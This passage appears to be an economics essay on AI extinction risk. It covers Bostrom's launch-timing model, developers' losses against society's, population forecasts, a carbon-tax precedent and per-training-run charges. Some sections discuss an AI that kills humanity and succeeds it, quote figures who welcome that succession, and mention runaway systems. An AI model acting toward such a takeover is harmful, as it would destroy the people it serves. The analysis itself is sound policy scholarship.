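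The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. In his basic model, a fraction m₀ of people die each year before the launch and m₁ after it, and safety work shrinks the risk at a rate r. Waiting a little longer lowers the risk, but some people die before they can benefit. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

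p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the best waiting times are:

| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |
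| *Risk at launch, after any wait* | *69%* | *19%* | *3.4%* |

Waiting achieves little if safety work is slow, and only a short wait is needed if it is fast. At the 1% risk in the developer's example, launching immediately is best under the model unless safety work is fast enough to remove more than about 91% of the risk in a year. Launching now gives each person an expected 1,386 years of life, compared with 1,366 for waiting a full year for a perfectly safe system.

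More detailed versions of the model make the advice somewhat more cautious. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they release it, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of these versions, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system, the best plan is to launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a date in advance.

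### Criticisms and replies

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says his results don't by themselves support any policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and a badly designed pause could push development into secret military projects or become a permanent ban. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's disclaimer too convenient and accuses him of a motte-and-bailey tactic, advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom has replied to similar complaints that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex ethics, and that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist.

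Haggstrom's stronger objection is that the model counts how long and how well people live but largely ignores what they want. Many living people want humanity to continue, and even a modest preference of this kind makes the best wait before launch much longer. Suppose the risk is 20% today and shrinks by 10% a year. If people would give up a tenth of their own expected years to make humanity safer, the best wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, since the old want a longer wait for their grandchildren's sake and the young want an early cure for their grandparents.

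Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and suggests that developers should need the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. A rise in average life expectancy can still leave most people worse off. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the fraction of people a launch kills. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% their 1,400 years would slightly raise the average, but hardly anyone would call it acceptable.

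Other critics say medicine may extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting longer. He models a sharp fall in ordinary death rates but doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is.

The basic model also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year. The real figure is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the population. This is compatible with an average of 40 remaining years because most people are young and will die much later. At the real death rate, waiting a year to remove a 1% risk gives an expected 1,390 years of life, slightly better than the 1,386 from launching now. If safety work shrinks the risk by 10% a year, using the real rate lowers the highest risk at which people should launch today from 19% to about 6%. Bostrom's main point still holds, since 6%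 is a very large risk, but his case for haste is weaker than the table suggests.

### Why the two answers differ

The promise of longer life drives Bostrom's result and has the same effect in Jones's earlier work. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines what one-time risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. In Jones's summary, someone who gains equally from every doubling of income would accept a 33% risk. People who get less from extra wealth would accept 2% or less, because they would rather have more years to enjoy what they already own. But if AI also halves death rates, even these cautious people would accept about 25%, because they care about their total risk of death and little about whether cancer or AI kills them.

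In the 2025 work, Jones takes the arrival of AI as given and lets people choose only how much to spend on safety beforehand, so they never have to give up AI's benefits to be safer. Bostrom lets people choose the date, but making AI safer then takes time, during which some of them die. A life expectancy of 1,400 years affects the two choices in opposite ways, because it makes delay more harmful but survival more valuable. If V in Jones's baseline were 35 times as large, to match Bostrom's longer lives with every year counting equally, the best level of safety spending would rise from 15.8% of GDP to about half of GDP. Someone who accepted both sets of assumptions would spend heavily on safety but not delay AI for long.

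In practice, the choices are hard to separate because, as Lashkari observes, most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Suppose Jones's baseline programme, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%, also delayed the launch. With Bostrom's 1,400 years and today's real death rate, living people would gain only if the delay were shorter than about six months, even if the programme cost no money. On the total view, the same cut in risk would easily justify a delay of several years.

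For people alive today, then, a launch may carry large benefits that the developer isn't paid for, as well as risks it doesn't pay for. A developer that ignored both could launch too late as easily as too early. But it would still spend too little on safety, because most of the benefit of that spending goes to others.

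## The gap between developers' losses and the full social loss

How much a developer underspends on safety depends on how its own potential loss compares with everyone else's. Anthropic is a convenient example because its shares are publicly traded, so its owners' stake has a market price. It is the first company devoted to building frontier AI models to sell shares to the public. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion on 18 November. By 3 December it was worth almost $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

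### A three-line calculation

The first line is the developer's own loss. Extinction would wipe out the full $2.2 trillion value of its shares, and limited liability means shareholders can't lose more than that. It would also kill the staff and main owners, which adds $0.1 trillion if there are 10,000 of them and each life is valued at $10 million. The total is $2.3 trillion, so a 1% risk of extinction costs the developer an expected $23 billion. The 10,000 is only a round number, but counting 50,000 people at $50 million each would only double the total. Adding the value of the shares to the value of the lives probably overstates the loss anyway, because the shares would be worth nothing to shareholders who had died.

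The second line covers everyone now alive. The American value of $10 million per life goes with a yearly output of about $85,000 per person. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, put world output at about $12,000 per person. If people everywhere pay the same share of their income for safety, the world average is

$10 million × 12,000 / 85,000 ≈ $1.4 million

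For 8 billion people, that comes to $11.2 quadrillion. The adjustment reflects what people can afford to pay, not what their lives are worth. Valuing everyone at the American figure would make the total seven times as large.

The third line covers future people. Suppose that 100 million people are born each year for a million years if humanity survives, and that each life is valued at the same $1.4 million. Discounted at a rate r, the births add up to about 100 million divided by r, which is 3.3 billion lives at 3%, 10 billion at 1% and 100 billion at 0.1%. Without discounting, the total is 100 trillion.

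| Whose losses count | Loss from extinction | Expected loss from a 1% risk | Multiple of the developer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $2.3 trillion | $23 billion | 1 |
| Everyone living | $11.2 quadrillion | $112 trillion | 4,900 |
| Living and future people, at 3% | $15.9 quadrillion | $159 trillion | 6,900 |
| Living and future people, at 1% | $25.2 quadrillion | $252 trillion | 11,000 |
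| Living and future people, at 0.1% | $151 quadrillion | $1.5 quadrillion | 66,000 |
| Living and future people, no discounting | $140 quintillion | $1.4 quintillion | 61 million |

The multiples would be the same for an extinction risk of 0.1% or 5%, because changing the risk scales every row by the same factor. Most of the gap between the developer's loss and society's exists before future people are counted. At a 3% discount rate, future people add about two-fifths to the loss of the living. At 1%, their loss is slightly larger than that of the living, and without discounting, the loss of the living is negligible by comparison.

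The second line implies that the average person would pay $14,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's output per person, and many people could never raise it. But if everyone paid only $1,200, a tenth of a year's output, the total would be $9.6 trillion, still more than 400 times the developer's $23 billion.

The gap remains large even when the developer's valuation changes substantially. Anthropic's value rose by almost half in the two weeks after its offering, and at the original price the social loss would have been about 7,000 times the company's value. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's latest private valuation target at $1.25 trillion, which would make the multiple about 8,300. A developer would have to be worth more than a hundred times the world's yearly output to stand to lose as much as everyone else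 does.

Anthropic's revenue in the nine months to September was $33.2 billion. At that rate, a delay that removed the whole 1% risk would be worth it to the company only if it cost less than about six months' revenue. But the table counts only losses, and a delay would also deprive other people of some of the technology's benefits.

### How many people the future could hold

The 100 trillion lives in the last row match the lowest main estimate in Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). Newberry assumes that humanity stays on Earth and survives for about a million years, roughly as long as a mammal species does. The estimate uses 11 billion lives per century, the population the United Nations projected for 2100. Over ten thousand centuries, that comes to about 100 trillion lives, a thousand times as many as there have been so far.

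The higher estimates come from space settlement and digital people, meaning minds that run on computers:

| Scenario | Biological lives | Lives if people are digital |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| The Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| All reachable galaxies | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

For the Solar System, Newberry notes that the Sun gives off about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, and scales the population up by the same factor. In this scenario, the settlement lasts 2.5 billion years, halfway to the Sun's expected end.

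Newberry's overall estimate is about 10³⁰ lives, but it depends almost entirely on how likely the largest scenarios are. A one-in-a-million chance of the last one would add 10⁴⁸. Newberry also reports 10²⁸ lives for a sceptic who sees only a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System, no chance of going further and almost no role for digital people. Multiplying those inputs gives about 10²³, which is a hundred thousand times fewer but still far above 100 trillion. The discrepancy looks like an error, and Newberry says the paper is a working draft that probably contains some.

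### Why the total could be much smaller

These estimates describe how many people could live if there were enough room and energy for them, but the actual number also depends on how many children people want to raise. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, ask what would happen if the whole world settled at the recent US fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman. Each generation would be smaller than the last, and births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million in 2350. Fewer than 30 billion people would ever be born after today, compared with about 120 billion so far, so four-fifths of all human births would already have happened, even without a catastrophe.

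Geruso and Spears treat this as a risk rather than a forecast. They cite a projection that gives a 90% chance of fertility staying below replacement until 2300, and they know of no country where fertility has fallen low and then recovered for good to a level that prevents population decline. In a review of their later book, Karpf objects that they too quickly dismiss the possibility that later generations will want something different. The objection is reasonable for a projection over centuries, since nobody in 1726 could have guessed today's family sizes. It applies even more strongly to *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025), which extends a recent five-year trend until the last people die in 2394.

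Thorstad has criticised such calculations on other grounds. They often leave out the risks of later centuries and rely on the assumption that people will fill whatever space is available. If a 1-in-6 risk per century persisted, humanity could expect to last only about 550 more years, with 55 billion births in that time.

| Future without discounting | Future lives | Multiple of the developer's loss |
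|---|---|---|
| Fertility stays at the US rate | Under 30 billion | Under 23,000 |
| 1-in-6 risk in every century | 55 billion | 38,000 |
| A million years on Earth | 100 trillion | 61 million |
| Newberry's overall estimate | 10³⁰ | 6 × 10²³ |

Which future we assume matters much less with discounting. At a 3% discount rate, discounted births in Geruso and Spears's scenario of a shrinking population still total about 4 billion. This is slightly more than in the three-line calculation because births start at 140 million a year.

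### Is extinction uniquely costly?

Parfit thought that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because the survivors of the second war could rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden accept the total view for the sake of argument but question whether the survivors would rebuild. Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have, and the standard economic models of fertility mostly do not predict a recovery.

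Suppose a nuclear war kills half of humanity and destroys half of all factories, machines and buildings. Each survivor has as much equipment to work with as before, so wages and wealth per person stay the same. In these models, parents decide how many children to have based on their own wages and wealth, not on the size of the world's population, so they have as many children as they would have had without the war. The population is therefore half what it would have been in every later generation, and half of all future people are never born.

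If the war kills people but leaves the equipment intact, the survivors are richer. They can afford more children, but their higher wages also mean they lose more income when they take time off work to raise them. Alexandrie and Eden find, in a widely used model by Robert Barro and Gary Becker, that the population partly recovers from losses of less than about 13% but shrinks further after larger losses that leave survivors. If social norms alone determine family size, the loss is permanent.

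Only the Malthusian model, in which land or other natural resources limit the population, reliably predicts a full recovery. But in that model, permanently adding to those resources also makes the population permanently larger, so preventing extinction is again not the only way to increase the future population.

The step from these models to cost-effectiveness needs one more assumption. Alexandrie and Eden suppose that governments already spread their prevention budgets so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of present lives. A dollar must then lower the probability of the half-war twice as much as it lowers the probability of extinction, because extinction kills twice as many people. To someone who cares about all generations, the value of that dollar is proportional to

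share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost

The ratio is 1 for both extinction (100% / 100%) and the half-war (50% / 50%). If the population recovered after the half-war, the ratio for that war would be close to zero, and extinction would deserve special priority.

Alexandrie and Eden design an alternative to extinction prevention. Anti-malaria bed nets save a life for about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If this makes the population permanently larger, and the future holds 10²⁴ lives, $100 spent this way adds 275 billion lives. That is about a thousand times an earlier estimate for spending on biosecurity. They warn against taking the number literally, because it requires the same fertility model to hold indefinitely.

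The assumption about budgets is also doubtful. Chevalier's low figure for US spending per life on asteroid defence suggests that governments do not equalise spending per life. And no one knows whether a society reduced to 1% of its size would keep having children at today's rate for thousands of years.

The developer's 1% risk of extinction still has the cost shown in the three-line calculation. If Alexandrie and Eden are right, the developer also ignores a large part of the future whenever it risks a disaster that leaves survivors. An AI accident that killed half of humanity and destroyed half its capital would cost half as much as extinction in every row below the developer's.

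### Tiny chances of vast futures

Most of Newberry's 10³⁰ lives are in futures that few people would consider likely. Suppose a government can either save a million living people for certain or buy a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of a future with 10⁵⁴ lives. The second option has an expected value of 10³⁰ lives, so a planner who maximises expected wellbeing must choose it and let the million die. The money would almost certainly achieve nothing, and most people would refuse to spend it this way.

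Refusing the gamble also causes a problem. Someone who can save the million lives for certain could trade that for a 99% chance of saving a hundred times as many. That looks like a good trade, and so does each further trade on the same terms. But after about 5,500 trades, the chance of saving anyone has fallen to 1 in 10²⁴. Someone who rejects the final gamble must either refuse a trade that looks just like the one before it or accept that a series of improvements can lead to something worse.

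A simple alternative, ignoring all chances below a cut-off such as one in a billion, can miss a large total risk made up of many small ones. Ten billion separate actions that each carry a one in ten billion risk of extinction would together have a 63% chance of causing it, and the rule would ignore every one of them.

The developer's 1% risk is far above any sensible cut-off for ignoring small probabilities. The chance of filling the galaxy may be tiny, so a person who ignores tiny chances can drop the space scenarios and still count the 100 trillion lives on Earth, or the 30 billion. Small safety measures are a harder case. If a regulation lowers the risk by one in a billion, its expected benefit to living people is eight lives, and nearly all of its value on the total view comes from a very unlikely success.

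Another objection is that preventing near-term extinction may not lead to a vast future. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that reducing the risk may mostly raise the probability of futures only slightly better than those in which humans soon die out. For example, a civilisation that barely survives one dangerous AI may well be destroyed by the next. But if later dangers are unrelated to this one, removing a 1% risk makes every longer future about 1% more likely, including the best ones. The objection is therefore persuasive only if there is reason to think that narrow escapes happen mainly in worlds where humanity would die out before long anyway.

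### AI successors

The AI systems that replaced us might also have good lives. If there were trillions of such lives, the total view would count them just as it counts ours. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median probability that computers could in principle have subjective experience was 90%. That makes the possibility hard to dismiss, though conscious systems would not necessarily have good lives.

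Some prominent people in AI welcome the idea of AI succeeding humanity. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has said "we should not resist succession", and that if humans were holding the universe back, their extinction would be OK. Google's cofounder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to protect human consciousness "speciesist" (Jacobin, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, 2024). On this view, favouring a mind because it is human is a prejudice, and what matters is the amount of intelligence or wellbeing.

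Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, argues that such beliefs are dangerous inside AI companies. He worries less about people who value the spread of intelligence than about utilitarians, who value total wellbeing, because the utilitarian view sounds kind. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the influential utilitarians he names wants extinction, and that their ideal may be closer to Bostrom's proposal to reserve a sliver of the future for humans. But he fears they would accept some risk of extinction for the chance of a vast number of happy AIs.

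He proposes instead that we weight each being's wellbeing by how closely connected we are to it, a theory he calls Eigenism. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, one critic complains that he rejects impartiality mainly because he dislikes its conclusions, and points out that slave owners would have disliked them too. This is a fair reply to his argument that impartiality's conclusions are unpopular, but it does not address his other argument, that a small group should not gamble with everyone's lives. That argument is about an externality, and one can accept it without accepting Eigenism.

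Even on the total view, succession is a weak reason to accept the developer's risk. If an AI that kills everyone has a chance q of creating as many good lives as humanity would have had, the expected loss of future lives shrinks by the fraction q. A 10% chance lowers the undiscounted multiple from 61 million to 55 million.

The calculation changes if digital lives are far more numerous. Newberry's figures allow 10,000 times as many digital as biological lives on Earth, so a q of 1 in 10,000 could make up for the loss. But humanity could also create happy digital minds if it survived, so extinction would be better only if an AI that had just killed 8 billion people were more likely to create them than we are. Another comment in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* argues against this, saying that a misaligned AI would pursue whatever arbitrary goals it happened to have, not anyone's wellbeing.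 The main argument that an AI would be more likely to create such minds is that people might permanently forbid them, which is the kind of democratic choice Hendrycks wants to protect.

None of these lives would benefit the people the AI killed. On a strict person-affecting view, creating new lives, whether AI or human, is not a gain, so it would not offset any of the loss to the living. On Frick's view, the answer depends on whether machines could carry on what was valuable about humanity.

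### Where the moral views matter

On all of these views, living people stand to lose hundreds or thousands of times as much as the developer. That conclusion doesn't depend on counting future people or choosing a particular discount rate. On the total view, good AI successors could make up for those deaths, but the people killed would still have lost their lives, and the developer would still not pay for that loss.

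The multiple reaches the millions only if lives that never start count as losses, the discount rate is close to zero, and the future is long and full of people. With a discount rate of at least 0.1%, or fewer than 100 billion future births, the multiple stays below 70,000. Counting lives only above a critical level of welfare would reduce the third line but not eliminate it. If future generations matter only because living people care about them, and each living person would pay $100 for posterity, that concern adds less than 1% to the second line.

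As Jones's model showed, a larger multiple doesn't call for a proportionally larger safety budget. The moral views differ more over which risks are small enough to take. Suppose a launch would earn the developer $1 trillion if humanity survives, and nobody else gains from it. The launch is then worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below these limits:

| Losses that count | Highest acceptable risk |
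|---|---|
| The developer's own | 30% |
| Everyone living | 1 in 11,000 |
| Living and future people, at 3% | 1 in 16,000 |
| Living and future people, at 1% | 1 in 25,000 |
| Living and future people, at 0.1% | 1 in 150,000 |
| Living and future people, no discounting | 1 in 140 million |

The 30% limit is surely too high for real executives, who would want far more than the standard rate to accept so large a chance of dying. Benefits to users and patients would raise all the other limits, perhaps by a lot if AI cured major diseases. But if the company's profit is the only gain, a 1% risk exceeds every limit except the developer's own. Whether a launch with a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable would depend on whether one takes the total view or the person-affecting view.

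## The social cost of carbon as a precedent

A developer that had to pay in advance for the risk it imposes on others would have a reason to reduce that risk. Economists call such a payment a corrective tax. In the wood stove example, a tax of $8 a fire, equal to the harm from the smoke, would raise the household's cost to $13 for a fire worth $9, so the household wouldn't light it. The tax would work even if the neighbours made no offer or hadn't been born yet, but the government would have to know the size of the harm.

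The best-developed attempt to calculate such a figure for later generations comes from climate policy. The social cost of carbon is the money value of all the harm, minus any benefits, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. US agencies used it in cost-benefit analysis, where they counted each tonne that a regulation prevented as a benefit of that size, but they never charged anyone this amount.

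### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a price

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) last revised the figure in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). Its analysts began with projections of population, income and emissions up to 2300, and then took four steps:

1. They ran a climate model with and without some extra carbon dioxide. The difference is the warming that the extra gas causes.
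2. They estimated what that warming would do to such things as harvests, health, energy use and coastlines.
3. They converted the damage into money, for example by counting deaths at the value of a statistical life.
4. They discounted each year's damage back to the year of the emission and added up the results.

They repeated this many times with randomly varied inputs, used three sets of damage estimates, and averaged the results. The first three rows below are the EPA's values in 2020 dollars. Its discount rates start near the rate at the top of each column and then change over time. The last row comes from a simpler calculation with constant rates.

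| | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 | $120 | $190 | $340 |
| A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2050 | $200 | $310 | $480 |
| A tonne of methane emitted in 2020 | $1,300 | $1,600 | $2,300 |
| $1,000 of damage a century after the emission | $85 | $138 | $226 |

The best-known of these figures is $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide. At that price, burning a US gallon of petrol, which releases about 9 kg of carbon dioxide, does about $1.70 of harm. Lowering the starting discount rate from 2.5% to 1.5% nearly triples the value for carbon dioxide, which is roughly the effect it would have if all the damage came a century after the emission. The rate matters less for methane, which breaks down much faster and does more of its harm early.

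Maureen Cropper, an economist who reviewed the EPA's work on the social cost of carbon for the agency, called it a "huge advance" (*Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions*, 2023). The EPA thought its values were probably too low because they leave out most damage from extreme weather, changes in rainfall and climate tipping points, in effect counting that damage as zero.

### A price that governments can withdraw

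The EPA began using the social cost of carbon regularly after a federal appeals court ruling in 2008. The Department of Transportation had set a fuel economy standard without considering the value of lower emissions, and the court told it that this value "is certainly not zero". The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) then provided the first official values, with a central figure of $21 for a tonne emitted in 2010. By late 2013, newer versions of the same three climate-economy models had raised that figure to $32, with no change in the discount rates.

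President Trump disbanded the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases in March 2017. For the rest of his term, the EPA tried to count only damage within the United States and discounted it at 3% and 7%. President Biden brought the group back in 2021, and its *Technical Support Document* (2021) temporarily restored the earlier values, adjusted for inflation. At a 3% discount rate, this put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $51. The EPA published its $190 estimate in November 2023.

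In January 2025 Trump disbanded the group again. That May, in a White House memo titled *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions and expected exceptions to be "few to none". Clark called the uncertainties too great, including those about future population growth and the choice of discount rate. If an appeals court required such a calculation, agencies were to ask the Justice Department about their options for not applying the ruling more widely. According to Friedman, the economist Michael Greenstone told The New York Times that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

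An agency that leaves a harm out of a cost-benefit analysis values it at zero. Clark is right that the estimates of $120 and $340 are uncertain, but both are more plausible than zero.

In 2026 the government moved to repeal rules that the price had helped to justify. In February the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases "threaten the public health and welfare of current and future generations". That finding had supported federal emissions rules for more than 15 years (Carbon Brief, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*). The EPA expects the repeal of its vehicle standards to save Americans money, but Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates that it will cost them more than $700 billion over about 25 years. In late October the administration announced that it would also rescind the 2024 limits on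 methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*). The EPA had published its $190 figure as part of the analysis for those limits.

The official price went from $51 to $190 to nothing in just over four years, and Clark's memo contained no lower estimate of the harm. The people with the most at stake had no say in either change. A tax written into law would be harder to remove than a number in an agency report, but a later legislature could still repeal it.

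### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, the economist who proposed averaging discount weights, thought extreme outcomes could matter more than everything the standard climate models include. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) estimates a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, if governments tighten their policies only gradually. Weitzman called these estimates extremely crude guesses. He mainly argued that the economic analysis depends on how quickly such probabilities shrink as the outcomes get worse.

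Suppose η is 2, as in Weitzman's examples. Then an extra unit of consumption is worth four times as much to someone who consumes half as much. The table shows that value multiplied by the chance of consumption falling that low. Each further tenfold drop in consumption is ten times less likely than the one before in the first case, and a thousand times less likely in the second.

| Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Chance, falling slowly | Value × chance | Chance, falling fast | Value × chance |
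|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

If the chance of an outcome falls fast as outcomes get worse, the worst ones add almost nothing to the total and an analyst can ignore them. If it falls slowly, each worse outcome adds more than the last, and the total has no limit. Taken literally, the second case implies that people today should give up almost everything to guarantee their descendants one extra unit of consumption.

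Weitzman argued that the slow case is hard to rule out. Extreme events are rare, so there is little past data on how often they happen. Even if the true probabilities fall fast, an analyst estimating the spread of outcomes from limited data must allow for it being much larger than it looks. This makes the estimated probability of extreme outcomes fall more slowly, giving the estimated distribution a fat tail.

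Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption and tying it to an assumed value of survival, λ (lambda). λ works like the value of a statistical life, measured in multiples of consumption. Under the dismal theorem, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ grows, however much data people have collected.

The value of survival also determines what people should pay to remove a risk. With η at 2, Weitzman's equations imply that the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of catastrophe is

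qλ / (1 + qλ)

| Assumed value of survival, λ | To remove a 0.5% risk | To remove a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 99.98% | 50% |

The 83% is Weitzman's own example. A λ of 100 roughly matches standard values of a statistical life. He presumed that the survival of civilisation was worth much more, but did not claim to know how much. Different moral views about extinction would lead to very different values of λ. If only living people count, 100 is about right, because each of them would lose one life. Counting 100 trillion future lives without discounting makes the loss about 12,500 times as large, which would push λ above a million.

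### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Society would then have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000, and no society behaves like that.

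Nordhaus also doubted that the tail was fat enough for the theorem to hold. He used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. He then examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Very large falls were rare enough that the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, which he considered higher than people's behaviour normally suggests. He concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", but that economists should keep watching for one. His examples of other extreme events included "robotic enslavement".

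In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), a response to an earlier version of these objections, Weitzman agreed that capping the damage or the value of survival easily removes the infinity, but argued that the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the cap. The figures in the table support this point, since raising λ from 100 to 1,000 increases the price of removing a 0.5% risk from a third of consumption to five-sixths.

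This part of the argument applies directly to AI. Extinction is a single outcome, so its expected cost can be finite without any assumption about tails, but that cost still depends on the value someone assigns to survival. Nordhaus's economic data are less helpful for AI because they cover only disasters that humanity survived.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among dangers that might be comparable to climate change, though his intuition was that climate change was more critical. He gave reasons for two of the other dangers, asteroids and genetically modified crops. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and natural selection has already tested countless genetic mutations, which makes a disaster from modified crops less likely. There is no such record for AI systems more capable than people, so by this reasoning AI is more like climate change than like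 asteroids.

Nordhaus also argued that a possible catastrophe should affect a policy only to the extent that the policy changes the catastrophe's probability or severity. If no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would be no reason to spend more on asteroid defence. Similarly, a tax on an AI developer should depend on how much risk its own system adds, not on the total risk from AI.

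### Where carbon and AI differ

Each tonne of carbon dioxide does some harm, and the harm builds up over billions of tonnes. Extinction either happens or does not, but the tiny risks from many AI training runs also add up, so a government could still charge each run for the probability of extinction it adds.

A harder problem is that nobody could check the charge afterwards. Climate scientists can compare their forecasts with measured temperatures and correct the price of carbon. But we would expect everyone to survive a training run whether the risk of extinction was zero, one in a million or one in a thousand, so their survival wouldn't show whether the charge was right.

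The link between carbon dioxide and warming rests on physics and direct measurements, including those of air trapped in ice up to 800,000 years ago, whereas estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on judgement. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Climate economics has weak spots too. Weitzman complained that its models estimate damage at very high temperatures by extending a formula that economists chose mainly because it was familiar. Even so, the EPA's values differ by a factor of less than three across its discount rates, while informed estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of thousands. Clark's argument that some numbers are too uncertain to use is therefore stronger for AI than for carbon.

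A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, which makes it a natural unit to tax. The risk from a training run or a unit of computing, however, depends on its use. Two runs can use the same number of chips for the same number of days, one to forecast the weather and the other to build an agent that can write and spread malicious software. A tax on computing would encourage developers to use less of it, but wouldn't reward them for testing a system or keeping it secure. Better algorithms would also let them build equally dangerous systems while paying less tax.

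Most of the damage from carbon will fall on people who will exist. The EPA took the size of later populations from projections and estimated how much warming would cost them. Unlike an official putting a price on extinction, it never had to decide whether it is better for more people to live. (On a strict person-affecting view, the non-identity problem still casts doubt on whether emissions make those people worse off.)

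### A charge for one training run

Suppose a regulator nevertheless concludes that a planned training run would add one in a million to the risk of extinction. That means 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. At $1.4 million per life, the average value used in the comparison of developers' and social losses, the corrective charge would be $11.2 billion. The developer already bears about $2.3 million of the expected loss, which is too little to affect the result.

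| Whose losses count | Charge |
|---|---|
| Americans now alive, at $10 million each | $3.3 billion |
| Everyone now alive | $11.2 billion |
| Living and future people, discounted at 3% | $15.9 billion |
| Living and future people, discounted at 1% | $25.2 billion |
| Everyone now alive and one later generation, weighted as in Jones's model | $34 billion |
| Living and future people, discounted at 0.1% | $151 billion |
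| Living and future people, no discounting | $140 trillion |

The first row counts only domestic effects, following the preference in Clark's memo. The charge that counts everyone now alive is about three months of Anthropic's revenue, which a leading developer might pay for a valuable enough system. The last charge is more than the world's yearly output, so it would amount to a ban.

An error in the risk estimate could easily matter more than the choice between most of these rows. The charge for living people alone should be $112 billion if the true risk were one in 100,000, and $1.1 billion if it were one in 10 million. By comparison, counting future people at a 1% discount rate slightly more than doubles the charge. A charge that is far too high also does harm, because it stops systems whose benefits to other people would have justified the risk.

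The developer would pay before training began, so the charge could influence its decision even though nobody could collect money after an extinction. The charge would also give the developer a reason to make the system safer. If $1 billion of safety work could halve the added risk, the charge for living people would fall by $5.6 billion. By the same logic, a project that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million should receive $11.2 billion. Developers would have a strong incentive to understate their risks and exaggerate their safety benefits, so someone independent would have to estimate both.

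Jones raises a simpler possibility at the end of his work on safety spending. He asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. He describes the externalities from AI labs as huge and thinks the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, but he leaves the question of a tax open and doesn't propose a rate.

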